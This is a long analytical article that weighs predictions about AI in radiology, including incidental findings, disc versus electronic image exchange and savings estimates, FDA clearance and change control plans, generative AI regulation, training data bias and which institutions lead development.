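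Chest CTs that doctors order for other reasons often show calcium in the heart's arteries, a known sign of heart disease that radiologists do not always mention. In *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (2023), Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues used software to find this calcium on old scans at Stanford. They then randomly assigned 173 patients who were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol, to be notified or to receive usual care. Six months later, 51.2% of the notified patients had a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% of the others. Statins prevent heart attacks in people at high risk, so the extra prescriptions probably helped some patients. The trial was too small and short to measure that, and it concerned a sign that radiologists could already see.

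The same trial supports the main objection to this kind of search. In the notified group, 15.1% of patients had further tests for coronary disease, compared with 2.3% in the other group. Some of those tests will have led to treatment, and others will have brought only cost and worry. Liability is another problem. An emergency doctor who orders a chest CT after a car crash may receive a warning about the patient's heart. If nobody acts on it and the patient later has a heart attack, a lawyer can point to the warning in the record. The patient may also have read the warning in the portal before a doctor could explain it.

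### The $200 million estimate

In his address as RSNA president in December 2024, Langlotz described a patient, Laine, who went to a second hospital for a biopsy of a suspicious lung nodule. That hospital needed her earlier scans, so she had to travel back to the first one and pay for a CD. AuntMinnie's *RSNA President* (2024) reports that the radiologist then saw that the nodule had not changed and cancelled the biopsy. Radiology Business' *RSNA president offers 6 ingredients for a ‘better AI future’* quotes him calling the CD "almost as old as the fax machine and just as useless".

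The seventh prediction's heading gives an annual saving of over $200 million without the arithmetic. An older study can illustrate how one could reach such a sum, though this is not Langlotz's own derivation. Medical Xpress (2011) describes patients who moved between emergency departments with their scans on a disc. Staff could load 78% of the discs, and the patients whose discs loaded then had 16% fewer CT scans, 1.2 each instead of 1.4. That is about 0.22 fewer scans per patient, or about 490,000 fewer a year across the 2.2 million annual transfers in the United States. Nafziger (2011), in *CDs could cut down on unneeded imaging tests*, gives the total as half a million. At an assumed $400 per scan, 490,000 scans would cost $196 million.

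This calculation overstates the benefit of online exchange, because the study compared discs that worked with discs that did not. Discs alone could provide most of the saving. If every transferred patient carried a disc and a network helped only the 22% whose discs failed, the network would prevent about 108,000 scans, saving $43 million at the same price.

Other estimates vary widely. i360Gov's *In Houston imaging is included in the HIE* cites University of Michigan researchers who put the national saving from image sharing at $19 million a year. AuntMinnie's *HIE cuts costs, but more savings may be possible* covers a study in Rochester, New York, which estimated that exchanging health records could save $2.57 per patient a year in repeat imaging. At that rate, saving $200 million would take 78 million patients.

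Discs also cost money to make and handle. AuntMinnie's *Ditching the disks for image sharing can yield huge savings* (2021) reports that Yale New Haven Health burned 142,000 discs in 2019 at $3.95 each, or about $560,000. After moving to electronic exchange, it saved over $650,000 in 2020 and expected to save more than $1 million in 2021. Two hundred health systems saving $1 million each would reach Langlotz's figure. But this is one large organisation's account of its own project, and the national figures are extrapolations, so none of this is the independent measurement needed to test the prediction.

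### How far hospitals have given up discs

In 2018, researchers telephoned 80 leading US hospitals to ask for copies of scans, and every one offered a CD, according to AuntMinnie's *CDs still prevail for giving patients access to images*. The American College of Radiology launched its #DitchTheDisk campaign the next year. *Moving Toward Seamless Interinstitutional Electronic Image Transfer* (2022) urged hospitals to sign contracts only with exchange companies that would begin sending images to one another's customers by 2024.

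Discs were still in use after that deadline, and in March 2026 the American College of Radiology, the RSNA and three other societies told the US government that they remained a frequent way to move scans between organisations (*ACR Comments on Sharing Diagnostic Images*). AuntMinnie's *Ditching the disc* pointed out in 2023 that nobody counts them, so it is hard to tell how quickly they are disappearing.

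A hospital with exchange software still needs discs when the other hospital can't receive images electronically. Reed Smith's *Survey results reveal the important need to ditch the disc* reports that more than three-quarters of the US children's hospitals surveyed could share images electronically, but half of the respondents said that other institutions couldn't or had incompatible systems. The radiology societies add that manufacturers implement the common standards inconsistently, that systems fail to match patients' identities, and that hospitals interpret privacy law too cautiously.

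The largest recent change came in August 2026 from Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. Its network already carried written reports and lower-quality copies of images. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases Care Everywhere diagnostic image exchange to tackle healthcare's 'CD problem'* (2026) explains that a doctor can now look at those copies, choose a scan and retrieve the full-quality version with one click. The software puts it in the local PACS, where it opens like any other scan. NYU Langone, a hospital on the network, imports about 15,000 imaging studies a month, so the time saved on each could add up.

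Epic also says its existing warnings about duplicate orders prevent more than 21,000 repeat scans a year. At $400 each, that is about $8 million. The new exchange could prevent more, since a doctor who knows about an earlier scan but cannot open it may still order another. For now the exchange connects hospitals that use Epic, but the company built it on open standards that other manufacturers could adopt.

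### What US rules require

Federal rules have done much more for written reports than for images. In March 2026 the radiology societies wrote that most government programmes for exchanging health data covered electronic health records but largely left out the PACS. The information-blocking rules are an exception because they limit when hospitals can withhold images, but they do not make one hospital's PACS compatible with another's. The societies also wanted images included in the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, a federally sponsored scheme that links health-record networks nationwide.

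Malcolm Benitz, president of the image-exchange company Medicom, writes that an earlier federal proposal included limited imaging requirements that were dropped from the final rule. In January 2026 the federal office for health information technology (ONC) asked for comments on setting imaging standards for the software it certifies. ONC's *Request for Information* describes the comments as a way to inform possible future rules, so the request itself did not require any changes.

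In July the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, set up a "Ditch the Disk" working group. The group is part of an initiative built on voluntary pledges, according to the American College of Radiology. Companies that sign promise to answer valid requests with full-quality images, the report and complete technical data. According to CMS's *Additional Use Case*, they also commit to eliminating discs "where digital exchange is possible", so patients whose next hospital cannot receive the images digitally would still need a disc.

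## Regulation, shared data and who leads medical AI

Langlotz's remaining four predictions concern the conditions for this progress. The eighth is that regulatory reform will speed up AI-based improvements in care. The ninth and tenth concern the scans used to train AI and the institutions that do the work. The first on his list is that radiology will stay ahead of the rest of medicine in AI.

### How the FDA clears imaging AI

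In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, and its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell it. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, about 97% of AI devices get that permission through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, usually by testing its accuracy on a set of scans. The FDA then clears the product for a stated use. Software that marks suspicious spots needs different evidence from software that scores a spot the radiologist has picked out.

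The underlying law dates from 1976, when most devices changed little after they went on sale. In February 2026 RSNA told the FDA that many AI models have to stay "locked" after clearance, although the hospitals using them keep changing. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can make a model less accurate. The company could often fix this by retraining the model on newer scans, but a significant change requires a new submission. In *The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology*, Evgeny Nikitin of Celsus described the same problem in Russia, where updating a product's certificate took at least six months, even if only the format of its reports had changed.

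### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's main remedy is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future updates before making them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law. The FDA released a draft of the detailed guidance in April 2023, six months before Langlotz's essay, so this reform was already under way when he predicted it. The FDA completed the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

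An FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), explains how a plan works:

1. The company lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. For each change, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it, including the scores that the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the risks and benefits of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product.
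5. When an update is ready, the company checks that the plan includes the change and that the new version has passed the agreed tests. If so, it records the result and releases the update without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, it will usually need a new submission.

The FDA's example is a system that highlights possible cancers in live images taken using an injected drug. The system's plan allows retraining to make the software faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to hospitals. If the company changes the dose of the drug, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not mention doses.

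A plan can also cover images from new sources, or retraining on more data from a particular group of patients to improve performance for them. It can't cover a change to the product's basic purpose, so a lung-nodule program could become better at finding nodules but couldn't become a fracture detector.

Most companies have not used these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025, called the low use a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The final guidance was new for much of that period, so use may grow. But a company can only include changes that it can specify in advance, which is difficult when the technology is changing this fast. RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans compulsory and to let radiologists report software problems directly to the agency.

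### What the FDA refused and what it left open

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that had already obtained one clearance for certain kinds of radiology AI release later products of those kinds without clearance. The companies would monitor those products after release instead. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that US rules are more burdensome than Europe's and lead companies to offer Americans narrower products.

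The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026, for reasons Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency looked at several years of clearances for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the tests or their results. Many came from companies with an earlier clearance, which is strong evidence that experience with one product doesn't guarantee good testing of the next. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice the software's errors. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark was a false alarm.

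RSNA had also opposed the petition, although Langlotz, as its president in 2024, had complained that regulators put too much emphasis on checks before a product goes on sale. The two positions are compatible because RSNA wants better monitoring after release but considers current monitoring too weak to replace those checks.

The rules for generative AI, the kind that writes draft reports, are less settled. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on some software that advises doctors. The researcher Bill Lotter, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expected little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyses images directly is still a device. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical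 Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. This is close to what Langlotz wanted, but the discussion paper changes no rules, and Covington thinks formal policy could be years away.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two products that draft reports from images. Aidoc's product received it in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and Harrison.ai's in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status gives a company more help from the FDA during review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

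The FDA seems more comfortable with new technology when its output is familiar. In September it cleared a DeepHealth chest X-ray product built on a foundation model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The product marks suspected abnormalities, as older detection software does, and does not write the report.

### Where AI may read alone

Europe has gone further than the United States on autonomous reading. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara received a European certificate, or CE mark, in September for software that can issue reports on normal breast-screening scans without a radiologist's review. The certificate allows the software to be used this way in 32 countries but does not require any screening programme to adopt it. In England's current trial, a radiologist still reads every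 mammogram.

In the United States, federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so AI could not read one alone even with FDA clearance. For generative AI on other scans, the discussion paper rates software as riskier the more it acts by itself and the more harm a mistake could do. It does not rule out autonomous reading or state what evidence a company would need. The American College of Radiology wants detection and diagnosis software to go only to people who could read the scans without it.

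### Faster approval and better care

Companies can now get some updates to hospitals sooner, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. But the prediction was about improvements in care, which few companies have measured.

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* covers a search for trials of cleared AI devices in all specialties. The researchers linked 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients from the start. Three devices, or 0.2%, had results on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial. The search may have missed some trials, particularly those that don't name the product, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the overall finding.

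Not every product needs such a trial. A program that measures organ size can be useful if its measurements are accurate. In his 2024 address, Langlotz asked for prospective trials where the stakes are high. Radiology Business reports that he also wanted developers to publish "model cards", which he compared to nutrition labels. A card describes the data used to train a model, so a children's hospital, for instance, can see if a product was trained only on data from adults. He called for an AI version of *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products, to compare products independently.

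Parts of this system exist. In February 2026 the American College of Radiology told the FDA about its registry, which tracks how products perform in practice, and its online catalogue of cleared products, which includes model cards. But the catalogue relies mainly on summaries that companies prepare for clearance, so it isn't the independent comparison Langlotz wanted.

Hospitals also get no dedicated payment for testing and monitoring AI. The college warned that small practices may have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. If regulators move more of the checking to after release, as Langlotz proposed, that work will need funding.

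### A petabyte of scans

Developers need scans to train and test these products, and Langlotz thinks they have far too few. In his 2024 address, he said that AI outside medicine was trained on over 100 times as much data as medical AI. AuntMinnie also quotes him as saying that the data from "just one institution can substantially close the data gap". Hospitals have the scans, but outside researchers generally can't use them.

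A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would hold two million CT scans if each took up 500 megabytes, or 100 million X-rays at 10 megabytes each. Actual file sizes vary a great deal.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, the open database that Langlotz helps to lead, is an obvious candidate to fulfill the ninth prediction. Several institutions set it up in 2020. It has images from more than 100,000 COVID-19 patients. If each patient had one CT scan of the assumed 500 megabytes, the images would take up about 50 terabytes. Reaching the target of one petabyte would take an average of 20 such scans per patient.

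Private collections can be larger. Nikitin said in 2023 that Celsus had gathered a quarter of a petabyte, but he wasn't sure the company needed it all, because storage was expensive and his team usually lacked the time or computing power to train on everything. A shared database four times that size would be of limited use to a university group that couldn't afford the computing power to process it.

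To get more data, Langlotz proposes letting patients donate their scans, with their names removed, as easily as they sign up to donate organs. This would respect patients' wishes, but the donors might not be representative of all patients. People who distrust hospitals or rarely visit one would probably donate less often.

### Why size does not remove bias

A larger database helps with groups that make up a small share of patients. If 1% of scans come from children, a collection of 10,000 CTs includes only 100 pediatric scans, too few to train a model or test it properly. A one-petabyte database of two million CTs would include 20,000. A developer could then measure how well a model works for children and retrain it if necessary, an update that a change control plan can cover.

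Other kinds of bias remain no matter how large the database is. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists several sources. The scans may come from a population unlike the one where hospitals will use the AI. Scanners and their settings differ, and the people who label the scans can introduce their own biases.

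Label errors are the hardest of these to fix with more data. Suppose the radiologists who label a database miss 10% of tumours in one group of patients and 20% in another. A model trained on their labels learns to call some of the missed tumours normal, more often in the second group. Ten times as many scans labelled by the same radiologists would contain the same errors in the same proportions. Testing the model against those labels would not reveal the problem, because the test would score the model as correct when it called a missed tumour normal. To find the errors, researchers need more reliable evidence, such as biopsies or the patients' later diagnoses.

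So the word "unbiased" in the ninth heading overstates what dataset size alone can achieve. Langlotz himself said in his 2024 address that a diverse team should guide the collection of training data from the first day, so that the resulting AI would be accurate for everyone.

### Universities and companies

Universities have done much of the work related to the other predictions, including Northwestern's drafting system, Stanford's RadGPT and the MASAI trial of AI in breast screening. University hospitals have patients, scans and specialists in one place, while RSNA notes that companies' access to real patient data varies.

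But MASAI tested a commercial program, and companies dominate the market. IntuitionLabs puts GE HealthCare first with 120 FDA authorisations, followed by Siemens Healthineers with 89 and Philips with 50. All three make scanners, which gives them an established route into hospitals. Aidoc, which specialises in AI, has 31. These totals count authorisations, including those for minor products, so they don't show who had the important ideas.

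Nikitin made a similar distinction in his 2023 reply to Langlotz. He agreed that teams should combine different kinds of expertise and said that each of his machine-learning teams included a doctor. He was less sure that universities would lead, and was confident that companies would remain important in getting AI into use. He runs such a company, but the authorisations support his view. A university can publish a good model without having the staff to get it cleared, connect it to hundreds of hospitals' systems and repair it when it fails.

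Universities and companies overlap, since academics also start companies, as Langlotz and Rajpurkar have done. The tenth prediction looks right about research, clinical trials and open data, where universities have been strongest, but wrong about the tools that hospitals buy, where companies have been strongest.

### Whether radiology still leads

Radiology has far more AI products than any other medical specialty. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers an analysis of 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, 76% of which were for radiology. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

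One estimate from May 2024 was that only 2% of radiology practices used AI tools. That figure is out of date because the FDA has cleared hundreds of products since then. The number of clearances doesn't measure use, though, since hospitals may not use what the FDA has cleared. RSNA wrote in its letter that radiology has the highest rate of both development and deployment of AI in medicine, but it cited only the share of cleared algorithms, which is evidence of development alone.

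The FDA's list also leaves out much of radiology's competition for the lead in medical AI. Software that writes a doctor's notes from the audio of an appointment is generally not a medical device, and neither is a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults. Radiology could therefore keep three-quarters of the cleared devices even if most doctors who use AI use it for something else. Note-taking software has a much larger potential market, because nearly every doctor writes notes and relatively few specialize in reading scans.

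Radiology's lead in medical AI was already open to question in 2023. Nikitin noted that more than half of Russia's regions had invested that year in software that predicts disease from patients' records, rather than in AI for radiology. He still considered imaging AI the more mature product, because machine learning is well suited to finding patterns in images. AI was then much worse than a doctor at combining everything known about a patient into useful advice. Language models have since become much better at this kind of task, which matters in every specialty.
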